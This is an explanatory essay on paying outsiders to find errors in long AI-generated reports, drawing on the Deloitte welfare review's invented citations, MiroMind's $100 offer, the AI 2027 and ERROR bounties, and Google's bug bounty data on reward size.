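# Cash rewards for outsiders who find errors in long AI-generated analyses

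## What is an error bounty, and what can be wrong in a long AI-generated analysis?

An error bounty is a standing public offer to pay outsiders for each verified error in a specified document or product. Software companies use bounties to find security flaws, and a few authors and groups of scientists have tried them on written work. A newer possible use is for AI-generated analyses, which are long reports with claims, sources, calculations and conclusions, written wholly or mostly by an AI system. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and the organisation that publishes it may not have the staff to check them.

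Outsiders sometimes report errors even when nobody has offered a reward. In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page review of the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare, written by the consulting firm Deloitte under a A$440,000 contract. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book well outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) recounts that Rudge had never heard of the book and knew at once that either an AI system had made it up or it was "the world's best kept secret". Rudge then alerted the press about the error.

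On 22 August a journalist sent the government a list of errors, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released with its emails. Deloitte had cited two books by Crawford that did not exist and a law journal article that apparently did not exist either. A fourth source, by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, was real but had the wrong title, and the journalist wrote that it argued against the kind of thing Deloitte had cited it for. A second list, in another set of the department's emails, followed five days later. Deloitte had quoted a Federal Court judge, whose name it misspelt, from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order contains neither those paragraphs nor the quoted words.

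People still dispute how much of the review an AI system wrote. In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte said its staff had used AI tools at the end of the job to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format citations, and that its reviewers had caught only some of the resulting mistakes. It also described a department-approved AI tool for analysing computer code. By Deloitte's account, people did most of the writing, with help from AI. Rudge concluded more harshly that AI had done "a core analytical task", so nobody could trust the recommendations (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The invented sources are the same kind of error however much of the review AI wrote.

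The government asked for A$97,587 back. The Greens (2025), who thought the refund far too small, put it at less than a quarter of the fee. A corrected version went online on 3 October. Within two weeks Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, described new citation errors in it, and two academics complained that Deloitte had replaced invented works with real ones of little relevance. Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October and admitted that staff had not followed its review procedures. Further corrections to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) appeared on 3 February 2026, seven months after the original.

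### The terms

Paying for such finds is an old idea. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades sent a cheque, long fixed at $2.56, to the first person to report each error in *The Art of Computer Programming*. In October 1995 Netscape brought the idea to commercial software with a "bugs bounty", which offered cash to users who found serious security flaws in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Today's bug bounties follow that pattern.

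The organiser offers the reward and decides which reports are valid. A finder is an outsider who looks for errors and reports them. Finders search the error surface, meaning all the places where an analysis could be wrong, including what it leaves out. That surface is large even counting only sentences. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a 2026 evaluation of AI research systems, samples roughly 200 sentences for each component of a system, from 20 tasks, because checking every sentence would be intractable.

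Coverage is the share of the errors in an analysis that finders have found and the organiser has confirmed, either by number or weighted by importance. It is hard to measure because the organiser can count the confirmed errors but doesn't know how many the analysis contained.

Findability is the probability that one finder who searches the document notices a given error. It depends on the finder as well as the error. On 1 July 2025, days before Deloitte delivered its final text, department staff went through the footnotes and sent back a list of twelve formatting problems, mostly broken links and misplaced page numbers. They missed the invented books. Rudge, who knew the supposed author's work, recognized one of them as fake on sight.

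Whether anyone notices an error depends heavily on its findability. If $n$ finders search independently and each has probability $p$ of noticing an error, the chance that at least one notices it is $1-(1-p)^n$. With twenty finders, that chance is about 64% for an error with 5% findability and about 10% for one with 0.5% findability. Real finders aren't independent, since they tend to click the same links and know the same literature, so these figures are probably too high for errors that are hard to find.

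Triage is the organiser's work of checking, sorting and ranking incoming reports, and the valid rate is the share of reports the organiser confirms. If fifty reports arrive and the organiser confirms ten, the valid rate is 20%. The organiser needs a rule for which reports to confirm. After the scandal broke, department staff checked the Deloitte footnotes one by one and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required". They used the second label for invented books, wrong publication years and misspelt names alike, and they gave one article by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt both labels, four pages apart. These staff checked carefully and had no money at stake, but if a bounty had attached cash to each label, people would have disputed the results.

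### Five kinds of error

A false fact is a statement about the world that is not so. Deloitte's account of what the judge had said is one. To confirm it, a checker has to get hold of the primary record, here a public court order, and compare. Many facts are less obliging. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, a study of claims in AI-written research reports, let their checkers choose between supported, contradictory and inconclusive, because the literature often fails to settle a claim either way. An organiser has to decide whether an inconclusive claim, stated as certain, earns the reward. (It seems to me that it should earn something, since a reader who relies on it is misled.)

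*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that do not exist from sources that exist but do not support the claim. The imaginary books attributed to Crawford are examples of the first kind. To check for these, a checker searches the publisher's catalogue and, if possible, asks the supposed author, as the journalist did. Strictly speaking, a failed search doesn't prove that a source does not exist, and the department's checkers often wrote only that they were "unable to find" an item. Misdescribed sources take longer to check because someone has to read them. Carney's article is an example, though Deloitte disputed that it was misdescribed.

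Wrong data and wrong calculations are the errors most like software bugs. Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging universities, which Deloitte again produced with AI help. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, relays Guardian Australia's finding that two costs in the appendix added up to A$659 million, while the printed total was A$399 million. Anyone can redo that sum, but it takes separate checks to confirm that the two costs are right and to find out whether any later figure used the printed total.

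In a broken inference, the conclusion does not follow even if the premises are all true. *TVIR* (2026), a project on reports that mix text and images, gives an obvious example in its scoring rules, where the results point to "unlikely to succeed" but the conclusion is "almost certain to succeed". More often, a step is missing. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes AI reports in which smooth prose hides a causal leap that the evidence doesn't support. A checker has to write out the premises and the conclusion, show the gap, and answer the objection that the author relied on a reasonable unstated assumption.

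A material omission is something the analysis leaves out that would matter to its conclusion. In *DealsFlow*, Tang and Carson (2026) had reviewers look for these in AI-written assessments of start-ups. A typical omission would be failing to mention that a company's official filings contradict its pitch. The checker needs to show that the missing fact is true, that the writer could have known it, and that it bears on the conclusion. A finder who reads only the document will not notice the omission, because no sentence in the document contains the error.

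Types of error can overlap. Deloitte's court quotation came with a case number from an unrelated migration case, so a single passage contained both a false fact and a bad source. Repeated errors also complicate counting. According to Deloitte's own list of corrections, the invented Crawford study of the welfare agency Centrelink appeared in six footnotes, which could count as one error or six. *TVIR* counts repeated statements of the same contradiction as one issue, and that seems a sensible default for a bounty too. Otherwise, the easiest way to earn money would be to find one bad reference and search for its other appearances.

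### How often AI research reports are wrong

Most measurements concern citations, and their results vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2025 benchmark, DRBench, which gave AI systems 100 PhD-level research tasks and tested whether each cited page supported the claim. The page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Anthropic's Claude with search. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites another evaluation, DeepTRACE, in which the figure ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Together, these results put the share of citations that fail between 6% and 60%, which is too wide a range for setting a budget. The two evaluations used different tasks, systems and tests of support. DRBench also assumed that the cited pages could be opened, so its results would not reflect citations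 to sources that don't exist.

A third benchmark, DRACO (2026), drew 100 tasks in ten fields from real use of the search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy. Both scores are marks against a rubric, so they don't mean that a third of all sentences were false.

The most informative numbers on reports that people use at work come from Tang and Carson. Their system reads start-ups' pitch decks for a British investment fund, gathers outside evidence and writes an assessment. Two analysts independently checked 240 cited claims in 20 reports against their sources, then settled their disagreements, with a third reviewer for the hard cases. The sources fully supported 84.2% of the claims and at least partly supported 93.3%, but ten claims had no support and 14 of the 20 reports needed correcting.

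Of the 29 corrections, twelve toned down claims that went further than their evidence, eight removed or replaced unsupported claims, six added omitted material issues, and only three repaired citations. In the Deloitte case, nearly all the errors that newspapers reported were in citations. My guess is that this difference reflects what outsiders can notice more than what was wrong. The Western Australian study fits that guess, because critics spotted its made-up references in early October 2026, starting with a post on Reddit, and the wrong sums came out later that month. The start-up sample is limited, though, because it covers one fund, two of the three reviewers were the fund's own analysts and the third helped write the study, and nobody rated how serious the errors were.

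In a harder test, Huang and colleagues picked out claims that looked important and risky from AI-written reports on specialist research questions, and had experts check them against the wider scientific literature as well as the cited sources. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports. The researchers had deliberately put errors into 120 of the claims. Of the other 501, 27.0% were unsupported.

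That figure counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, and a sentence fails if any part of it fails. The researchers deliberately chose risky claims, so the rate for all sentences is presumably lower. However, the remaining 501 claims include 23 that the researchers selected because they were well supported, and excluding them raises the rate to about 28%. The labels are also imperfect. Experts working alone judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly, and reached 90.9% after three rounds of auditing AI checkers' verdicts.

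If an analysis contains 200 checkable claims, about eight would have no support at the start-up study's rate, and 54 at the *DeepFact* rate. Neither rate will apply exactly to other kinds of document, but an organiser who sets aside money for only eight errors won't have enough to pay for 54 valid reports.

Newer models still misdescribe sources. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked AI systems whether anyone had already studied a given research question. Astra, Luna and Sonnet, three current models, described 18% to 24% of one class of merely related papers as near matches for the question. In a separate test, the researchers gave six systems the relevant papers directly, and independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 resulting near-match claims. Depending on the system, 58% to 90% of the errors on the harder questions appeared alongside a statement that the question was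 still open. So an answer could be right overall but misdescribe a source, and someone who checked only the overall answer would miss the error.

No comparable rate exists for errors of reasoning. *ReportLogic* sorts bad cases by type, but it uses reports that often lost in comparisons with others, so it shows what the failures look like and not how common they are. The *DeepFact* figure mixes faulty synthesis with faulty sourcing. The twelve overstated claims in the start-up study are perhaps the nearest thing to a count, but overstating a source is partly a citation error. Automatic scoring has not solved this problem. In an experiment in *DREAM* (2026), reports with planted reasoning flaws lost only about 9% on a standard score. A low measured rate of citation errors is therefore weak evidence that a report's arguments hold.

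### Why a report is harder to check than a program

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually send the organiser an input that triggers it, and the organiser can confirm the flaw by running the program. Confirming that a sentence is false means gathering and weighing evidence, and Huang and colleagues note that a single difficult claim can take hours. Even then the author may not agree. Deloitte told the department that its supposed conflict with Carney was "largely academic in nature" and misguided, because Carney objected to rigid systems and Deloitte was recommending flexible ones. That answer is not absurd, and no test run would settle the dispute. The exception is arithmetic, which a finder can rerun much like software if the organiser publishes the spreadsheet or code behind the numbers.

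Importance is also harder to judge from the error alone. The severity of a security flaw depends partly on where the program runs, but an organiser can often say what an attacker would gain from it. A wrong number in a report matters to the extent that a conclusion rests on it. The A$260 million gap in the Western Australian study sounds large, but the state government said it had been told that the modelling and findings stood regardless. That could well be true if the total appears only in an appendix table, but the recommendation might change if the comparison of merger options used it. To rank the error, someone has to trace the total through the document. The firm that wrote the study is best placed to do this, but it also has the largest stake in the result.

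Early errors can also spread, because an AI research system typically searches, takes notes, and writes later sections from what it has already gathered. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested six such systems on tasks chosen to expose their weaknesses and traced many of the failures to early errors that spread through the rest of the research. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the results don't show how common this is in ordinary use. If an analysis overstates the size of a market in its second section, the sales forecast in the fifth and the final recommendation may both rely on that figure, even though each passage is consistent with the one before.

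Bugs spread through programs too, but once a programmer fixes the faulty function, everything that calls it gets the corrected version. In prose, somebody has to find and rewrite each sentence that depends on the error. The academics complained, for example, that when Deloitte revised its references, it replaced an invented work with a real one but still had no relevant evidence for the claim that the reference was meant to support. Whoever writes a bounty's rules therefore has to decide whether the finder of an early error also gets credit for the later ones that follow from it, and who is responsible for finding those.

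## What happened when people were paid to find errors in written research?

The closest precedent for a bounty on AI-generated analyses is a 2026 offer from MiroMind, a company that sells an AI research system. The offer, called "Verifiable AI", promised subscribers $100 for each error they found in the system's answers, provided the company acknowledged the error.

### MiroMind's $100 offer

MiroMind's *What counts as a wrong answer* lists three types of error that the company will pay for. A factual error is a statement, presented as fact, that an authoritative source can disprove. An answer that is technically true but leaves out an exception that changes its practical meaning can also count as a factual error, but the finder has to name the exception and explain why it matters. A "non-existent reference" is a source that doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the system's answer attributes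 to it. A reasoning error is an identifiable break in an argument or calculation that leads to a wrong final answer.

These rules set a higher bar for reasoning errors than for factual ones. Reporting a false date would apparently earn $100 even if nothing depended on the date, but reporting a faulty inference earns nothing if the final answer is right. That seems reasonable for short questions with known answers. But readers of a long analysis usually can't check the conclusion themselves and have to rely on the argument, so a bad argument is a serious fault even when the conclusion is true.

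MiroMind also decided in advance what counts as proof. For medicine it accepts health authorities, peer-reviewed journals and official guidelines, for law it accepts statutes and court databases, and for finance it accepts regulators and company filings. It rejects Wikipedia, blogs, AI-generated summaries and news articles that lack a primary source. A finder with only a weak source can still submit a report, and the company's reviewers will look for a better source.

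The reviewers check a suspect reference by searching at least two databases, such as Google Scholar and the journal's own site. If none of them has the source as cited, the finder gets the reward. This is a sensible rule for sources that nobody can prove were invented, because the finder knows beforehand how much searching is enough.

MiroMind doesn't pay for predictions, matters of opinion (such as a complaint that an analysis isn't deep enough), faults in computer code, or errors caused by an ambiguous prompt. It excludes conversations of more than one prompt. It also excludes answers based on uploaded files, partly because other companies' software helps to process the files and may be at fault. A consultant's report typically draws on the client's own documents and ends with a forecast or a recommendation, so these rules would exclude much of what matters in it.

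MiroMind has another rule that suits a chatbot much better than a published document. It tries at least ten times to reproduce each error, and if it fails, it marks the claim inconclusive and gives the finder 14 days to send more evidence. AI systems often answer the same prompt differently each time. If an error appears in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that ten independent runs reproduce it at least once is $1-(1-q)^{10}$. That is about 65% for an error that appears in one run in ten and about 40% for one that appears in one run in twenty. A rare error could therefore mislead a user, yet its finder might get no reward. An organiser who offers a bounty on a fixed text can drop this rule, because everyone is looking at the same words.

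Only subscribers to MiroMind's Pro plan in Singapore or the United States, excluding five states, could take part. The company promised to pay only the first person to report each error. It capped payments at $500 a month and $3,000 in total, or five errors a month and thirty overall, so anyone who found a sixth error in a month had a reason to delay reporting it. It aimed to verify reports within seven days and said it would tend to favour the finder in borderline cases. It offered no formal appeal, "because we don't need one", so a finder who disagreed with a decision could only go back to the company that would have to pay.

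It's unclear how much money MiroMind committed to the rewards. It advertised "$10 million on the line", but further down the same page it gave the total committed as $1 million and said the budget would run out after 10,000 errors. At $100 per error, that comes to $1 million, so the smaller figure is probably right. With a cap of thirty errors per person, it would have taken at least 334 people to use up the budget.

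The offer was live by May 2026 and could run for at most six months, so it should have ended by the end of November. MiroMind does not appear to have published how many reports it received, how many it accepted or how much it paid. Other organisers can copy the rules, but they have no evidence yet of how well they work. Even one month's figure for the share of reports that were valid would have helped them work out how many staff they need.

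### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. People wrote it, but like the AI-generated analyses this report covers, it is long, makes many factual claims, and rests on appendices of data and modelling.

AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the scenario, offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, according to its *About Us*. It also offers at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication, so they had presumably caught many of the easy errors.

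The $250 reward for overturning a forecast is not much more than the $100 reward for finding a wrong date, given how much the work differs. Someone can spot a wrong date in a minute, but overturning a forecast may mean rebuilding the model behind it. The larger reward also depends on what the authors would have written if they had known about the error, which only they can say.

The AI Futures Project offers bets on disagreements that can't be settled yet. In a blog post about critics of its *AI 2027* scenario, written a few weeks after the launch, the project said it had many offers and had confirmed two. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would turn out less accurate, as judged in April 2028, than an earlier one by the same lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Both bets have outside judges,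 which neither the AI 2027 bounty terms nor MiroMind's rules provide for. Bets can cover the predictions that MiroMind excludes, but critics have to risk their own money and, if they are right, wait years to be paid.

The most detailed criticism was about the appendix that forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. Part of that forecast extrapolates AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system can complete 80% of the time. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the doubling before. The authors' central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

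$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months.}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit, lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. Johnson complained that "a sloth with an abacus" would get there within a few years too. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had put the trend into the model in a "quick-and-dirty way" and agreed to make its influence clearer. It still thought the trend was a real possibility, but said its views rested more on a separate forecast.

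In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went much further, in a critique almost as long as the appendix. One of titotal's many objections was that the results depended heavily on the 10% figure, but the authors had treated it as certain and given no good reason for choosing it.

Titotal also found an argument whose evidence supported the opposite conclusion. The authors had noted that AI companies used to wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it, and took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. But if companies finished the older models well before releasing them, more time passed between the older models and the newer ones than the release dates suggest, so recent progress has been slower.

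Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. Lifland disagreed with titotal about method, but agreed to delete the argument about release dates and promised several other changes to the write-up. Earlier in June, Lifland had released a revised model that already treated the 10% figure as uncertain. Lifland's willingness to engage with the criticism probably improved the forecast more than a small cash reward could have.

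It isn't clear what the bounty should have paid for these criticisms. The deleted argument looks like a plain $100 error, since its conclusion didn't follow from its premise. The objection to the curve is harder to classify. The formula did what the authors had described, and they granted that it was crude but kept their overall view, so the objection arguably didn't identify an error or change their minds. The short terms on the website don't define an error, though they link to further details. Neither those terms nor the reply to critics mentions a payment to anyone, so it's unclear how much the project has paid out.

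Money was a poor reason to do this work. If Titotal's critique of the forecast took forty hours of spare time, a $250 payment would have come to about $6 an hour. Titotal had been happy to ignore the forecast until it kept spreading, helped by a YouTube video with millions of views.

### ERROR

A group at the University of Bern has tried paying people both for looking for errors and for finding them. Its programme, Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR), is led by Malte Elson, Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan. It has 250,000 Swiss francs for February 2024 to January 2028, according to the university's *ERROR* page. The team picks influential papers, mostly in psychology, asks the authors for consent and for their data and code, and hires an expert to check each paper. The team then decides how serious any errors are.

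A reviewer gets a base fee of 250 to 1,000 francs and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The reviewed paper's authors also get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none, as Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* explained in August 2024. That gives authors a small reason to argue that an error is minor, but the ERROR team has the final say. At MiroMind and the AI Futures Project, the people who made the product or wrote the text decide whether it was wrong.

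ERROR planned to check 100 papers. Its budget averaged 2,500 francs per paper, no more than the top bonus alone, so the plan could work only if serious errors were fairly uncommon.

Getting authors' consent was a large obstacle. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers but had consent for only 17. Most authors never answered. Others had lost the data or said they couldn't legally share it. Elson had hoped that authors would like having a public report to show that someone had checked their work, but Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, found that some worried a bad result would hurt their reputations. Authors who agree probably keep tidier records and feel surer of their results than those who don't, so the papers that ERROR reviews may well have fewer errors than influential papers in general.

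The first review covered a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, on how to measure people's ability to hold back a response. Wessel had known Elson since college. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford University, concentrated on the paper's survey of earlier studies. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some relevant studies that Wessel had overlooked, and some numbers he had copied wrongly. None of this changed the results, and the journal's editor decided that a correction wasn't necessary. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* includes interviews with Wessel and Poldrack.

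Poldrack had checked only 10% of the studies in the survey. Wessel then had trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes and made a few new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error and never caught it. In a simulation reported by Nature, he estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data. So errors probably remained even after a well-qualified, paid reviewer with full access to the data had checked it and a cooperative author had every study rechecked.

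ERROR (2025) announced in January 2025 that its reviewer, Will Lowe, had found a much more serious problem in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues, which linked police use of lethal force to racial bias in the surrounding region. ERROR rated it a major error that affected a core conclusion, and recommended that the authors seek a correction, which is the most it can do. The authors publicised the finding themselves, and other researchers praised them for it. Such praise matters because ERROR can check only the work of people who volunteer.

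In July 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman posted a letter from Elson under the title *The ERROR project*. Elson wrote that the team had published four full reviews and that only the Hehman paper had a major error. A reader quoted another review, of a 2019 paper on genetically modified food, in which the reviewer described a small number of issues as probable typos. At least three of the four papers contained errors of some kind. One major error in four papers is a rate of 25%, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. That interval doesn't account for any bias from authors choosing whether to take part.

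With four reviews published, the project was also far behind schedule. To cover 100 papers in four years, the team needed to publish about one review every two weeks, or about thirty by the time of Elson's letter. A shortage of consenting authors can't explain the whole gap, because twelve more reviews were already under way in mid-2024.

Reviewers who accepted ERROR's money found errors, including one that undermined a paper's main result. But in April 2026 Science reported that ERROR could not recruit enough reviewers and was adding a journal. Science's headline, that cash doesn't work, goes further than the evidence. ERROR's published results don't compare different levels of pay, so they don't show whether doubling the fee would have helped.

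The fee was probably only part of the problem. Hussey told Nature that a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than the authors, and the reviewer also can't have a conflict of interest with them. Many of the people who qualify are doctoral students or postdocs, who may damage their careers by criticising senior colleagues. Wessel imagined offering $1,000 to a postdoc on $58,000 a year. That is a little less than a week's salary, so it pays well if the review takes two days but poorly if it takes two weeks. Either way, it doesn't make up for offending someone who may later sit on a hiring committee. A journal would presumably give reviewers a publication to put on their CVs, which may well be worth more than the fee in academic hiring.

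Some of these difficulties would be smaller for AI-generated analyses. An organiser that publishes its own report doesn't need anyone else's consent, and can release the spreadsheets and the AI system's notes along with the text. A postdoc also risks less by criticising an AI system's work than by criticising a professor's. But finding qualified people could be harder. Poldrack was reviewing a paper in his own specialty, whereas an AI-generated analysis may cover case law, cost estimates and medical evidence, and few people can check all three.

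### Smaller offers

Arslan offered a bounty for errors in his own papers years before he helped run ERROR. In *New rational athletics for boys and girls*, Arslan (2018) admitted that his first published paper had a typo in the title and that several later ones also contained mistakes. The only paper that had not yet needed a correction was also the only one for which a co-author had independently redone some of the central analyses. Arslan thought this was probably a coincidence, but it slightly supports paying for a full check.

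Arslan's *Bug Bounty Program* bases the reward for a coding error on what the error changes. An error earns €10 if it changes a number in the supplement, €50 if it changes a number in the main text but no conclusion, €200 if it changes a conclusion, and €400 if it changes the main conclusion in the abstract. Anyone who reports an error that someone else has already found gets a beer. Arslan set aside €2,500 in total and limited each person to five items.

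A missing citation also earns only a beer, even though Arslan thinks it can be a serious fault. People can argue endlessly about which citations a paper should have, so Arslan wanted neither side to gain much by arguing. MiroMind dealt with the same problem by refusing to pay for judgements at all. Arslan also pays more for errors in preprints than in published papers, because preprints are easier to fix. An organiser could similarly pay the most for errors found in an AI-generated analysis in the weeks before anyone acts on it.

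Arslan promised to post a note about each report beside the terms. There are no notes, so probably few people tried. An earlier online form, which offered no money, brought in one report. That report led to an erratum, but getting the journal to publish it took more than 40 emails from March to August, and paying the finder would not have made this faster.

In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi had a similar lack of response when he offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) in his online physics notes. He ran the contest through a research funder, the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI). Nobody entered, and Lisi forgot about it. FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 an AI agent working for someone called Arkadiy sent in six errors, and Lisi paid. By then the notes had grown from about 50 to more than 500, and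 Lisi pointed out that the errors had entered them many years after the contest. Probably nobody was looking for errors during the years without a claim, but an organiser might easily have taken the lack of claims as a sign that the notes were sound.

Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. Language models made those readers so productive that reports were arriving faster than he could read them. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at reports sent after 25 November 2026 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question. When he sampled recent reports at random, the vast majority repeated what other readers had already sent. Knuth insists on checking every correction himself, so his own time limits how many genuine errors he can fix.

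The size of the reward can't explain why Knuth received so many error reports while Lisi's offer was ignored, since Knuth's usual cheque is for $2.56 and Lisi's prize was $100. Knuth's books are famous, and programmers treat his cheques as trophies. Lisi's offer was an old website post that even its author had forgotten. An organiser with a dull report on pension administration should probably expect a response closer to Lisi's, at least until people start using AI agents to pursue every open bounty they can find.

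### Paying for findings or for time

MiroMind, Arslan and Lisi offered money only for findings, so someone who searched for a week and found nothing would have earned nothing. ERROR pays reviewers a fee for searching, plus a bonus for any errors they find. This difference matters most when a report is fairly good, because a reviewer is then more likely to find nothing.

Suppose a finder needs 15 minutes to check a cited claim and gets $100 for each unsupported one. In the start-up assessments that Tang and Carson studied, ten of 240 claims had no support, so the finder would have to check 24 claims on average to find one error. That would take six hours, and the finder would earn about $17 an hour. Among the risky claims that Huang and colleagues tested, 27% were unsupported, so the same finder would earn about $108 an hour. Both figures would be lower in practice, because finders miss some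 errors, organisers reject some reports, and someone else may have reported an error first.

Rewarding people for finding errors therefore draws them to bad reports rather than good ones. The reward also becomes a weaker incentive once people have reported the easy errors, because the rest take longer to find, and people will stop looking before finding all the hard ones.

A base fee can keep them looking. If a search takes $h$ hours, the finder values an hour at $w$ and expects $m$ payable errors, and the organiser pays a base fee $b$ plus $r$ per error, the search is worth doing when

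$$b+rm\ge wh.$$

If an hour is worth $50, a finder who expects to find one error in six hours does $300 of work for an expected reward of $100, so the organiser has to add a base fee of $200. Raising the reward to $300 instead would cost the organiser the same on average, but the finder would bear all the risk. Someone who spends six hours on a sound report and gets nothing is unlikely to come back for the next one.

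A base fee also gives the organiser a record of what someone checked. Poldrack reported checking 10% of the studies in Wessel's survey, so Wessel knew that the other 90% needed attention. Lisi didn't know how much of his notes people had checked, because those who found no errors earned nothing and had no reason to write in.

The drawback of paying for time is that the organiser has to trust the reviewer, who could skim the report, point out two typos and collect the fee. ERROR's bonus makes that less tempting, and the team chooses its reviewers carefully, but it has struggled to find enough of them. With an open offer, the organiser doesn't have to choose reviewers. Nobody had asked Chris Rudge to check the Deloitte review, and an organiser listing reviewers for a report on a welfare IT system could easily have left Rudge out.

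An organiser can use both methods on the same report, paying a fixed fee for one complete check and an open reward for any errors other people find. If the report has 200 checkable claims, checking them all at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours and costs $2,500 at $50 an hour, whether eight of the claims are unsupported or 54. An open reward of $100 per error would cost $800 in the first case and $5,400 in the second if finders caught them all, and the organiser won't know the amount beforehand.

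## How does the size of the reward change what gets found?

In July 2024 Google more than tripled the top reward in its main bug bounty, from $31,337 to $101,010. It had hardly changed its rewards since 2013, so the increase is an unusually good chance to study how larger rewards affect what people find. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the bugs that outsiders found before and after the increase.

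The records cover 957 bugs from 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024, eighteen months at the old rewards and six at the new ones. The researchers counted only confirmed security flaws, merged duplicates, and dated each bug by when the finder reported it. They left out bugs from grants and special events, which Google often aims at its best finders. A general rise in bug hunting could look like an effect of the new rewards, so they also tracked two other Google bounties whose posted rewards stayed the same, one for ways of abusing its products and one for open-source software.

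Confirmed bugs rose about 37%, from 35.4 a month to 48.3. They also rose 11% in the two comparison programmes, so the reward may account for an increase of only about 25%.

The average payment per bug rose much faster, by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Google's elasticity, the percentage change in bugs reported divided by the percentage change in reward, was 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.45), so doubling the reward would bring in about 20% more bugs. Multiplying the monthly bugs by the average payment suggests that Google's spending rose from about $53,000 a month to about $202,000. Each additional bug therefore cost Google roughly $11,500.

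### Google's finders went after different bugs

That would be a terrible price for more of the same bugs, but the mix changed as well. Wang and colleagues calculated separate elasticities for three overlapping groups of valuable bugs:

| Type of bug | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier (the most sensitive systems) | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
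| High severity (rated high or critical) | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The top-tier elasticity of 7.24 is based on few bugs. Finders reported about six in the eighteen months before the increase and about twenty in the six months after it. That is a tenfold rise in the monthly rate, but a few more bugs in the earlier period would have made the elasticity much smaller, which is why the interval is so wide. The high-merit figure isn't very stable either, since an earlier version of the study put it at 2.16. Reports of severe bugs responded no more to the increase than reports of bugs in general. It's reasonable to conclude that finders looked harder at Google's most sensitive systems, but the 7.24 estimate is too uncertain to use for setting a budget.

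Finders diverted some of the extra attention from ordinary Google applications. These applications' share of all bugs fell from roughly 29% to 14%, which implies a drop from about ten bugs a month to about seven. Google had raised the rewards for them too, but by less than for highly sensitive applications. Under the old rules, the worst kind of flaw earned $31,337 in either kind of application. Under the new rules, it earned $75,000 in an ordinary application and $101,010 in a highly sensitive one. Finders seem to have responded to the gap between the rewards as well as to their size.

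The number of newcomers each month did not rise noticeably, and most newcomers never found a real bug, but a few very productive ones account for much of the overall increase. Finders who had taken part before July 2024 reported fewer bugs in total, as is normal when people drift away, but more top-tier and high-merit ones. The money therefore attracted a few experts and redirected some existing finders towards more valuable bugs. An organiser with a long AI-generated analysis might want the same result, since one tax lawyer may be more useful than fifty people clicking on links.

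The reward may not have caused all of this. In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the bugs, into a separate programme with its own announcement. When Wang and colleagues removed the cloud bugs from both periods, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. They also fitted trend lines on either side of July 2024 and tested for a jump or a change of slope. For bugs overall, neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That test may be too strict, because a serious bug can take months to find.

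Google also rewrote the categories in its reward table when it raised the rewards, so some bugs may have moved into the top tier because of the new definitions. But high-merit bugs also increased, and merit is judged separately, so the new definitions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

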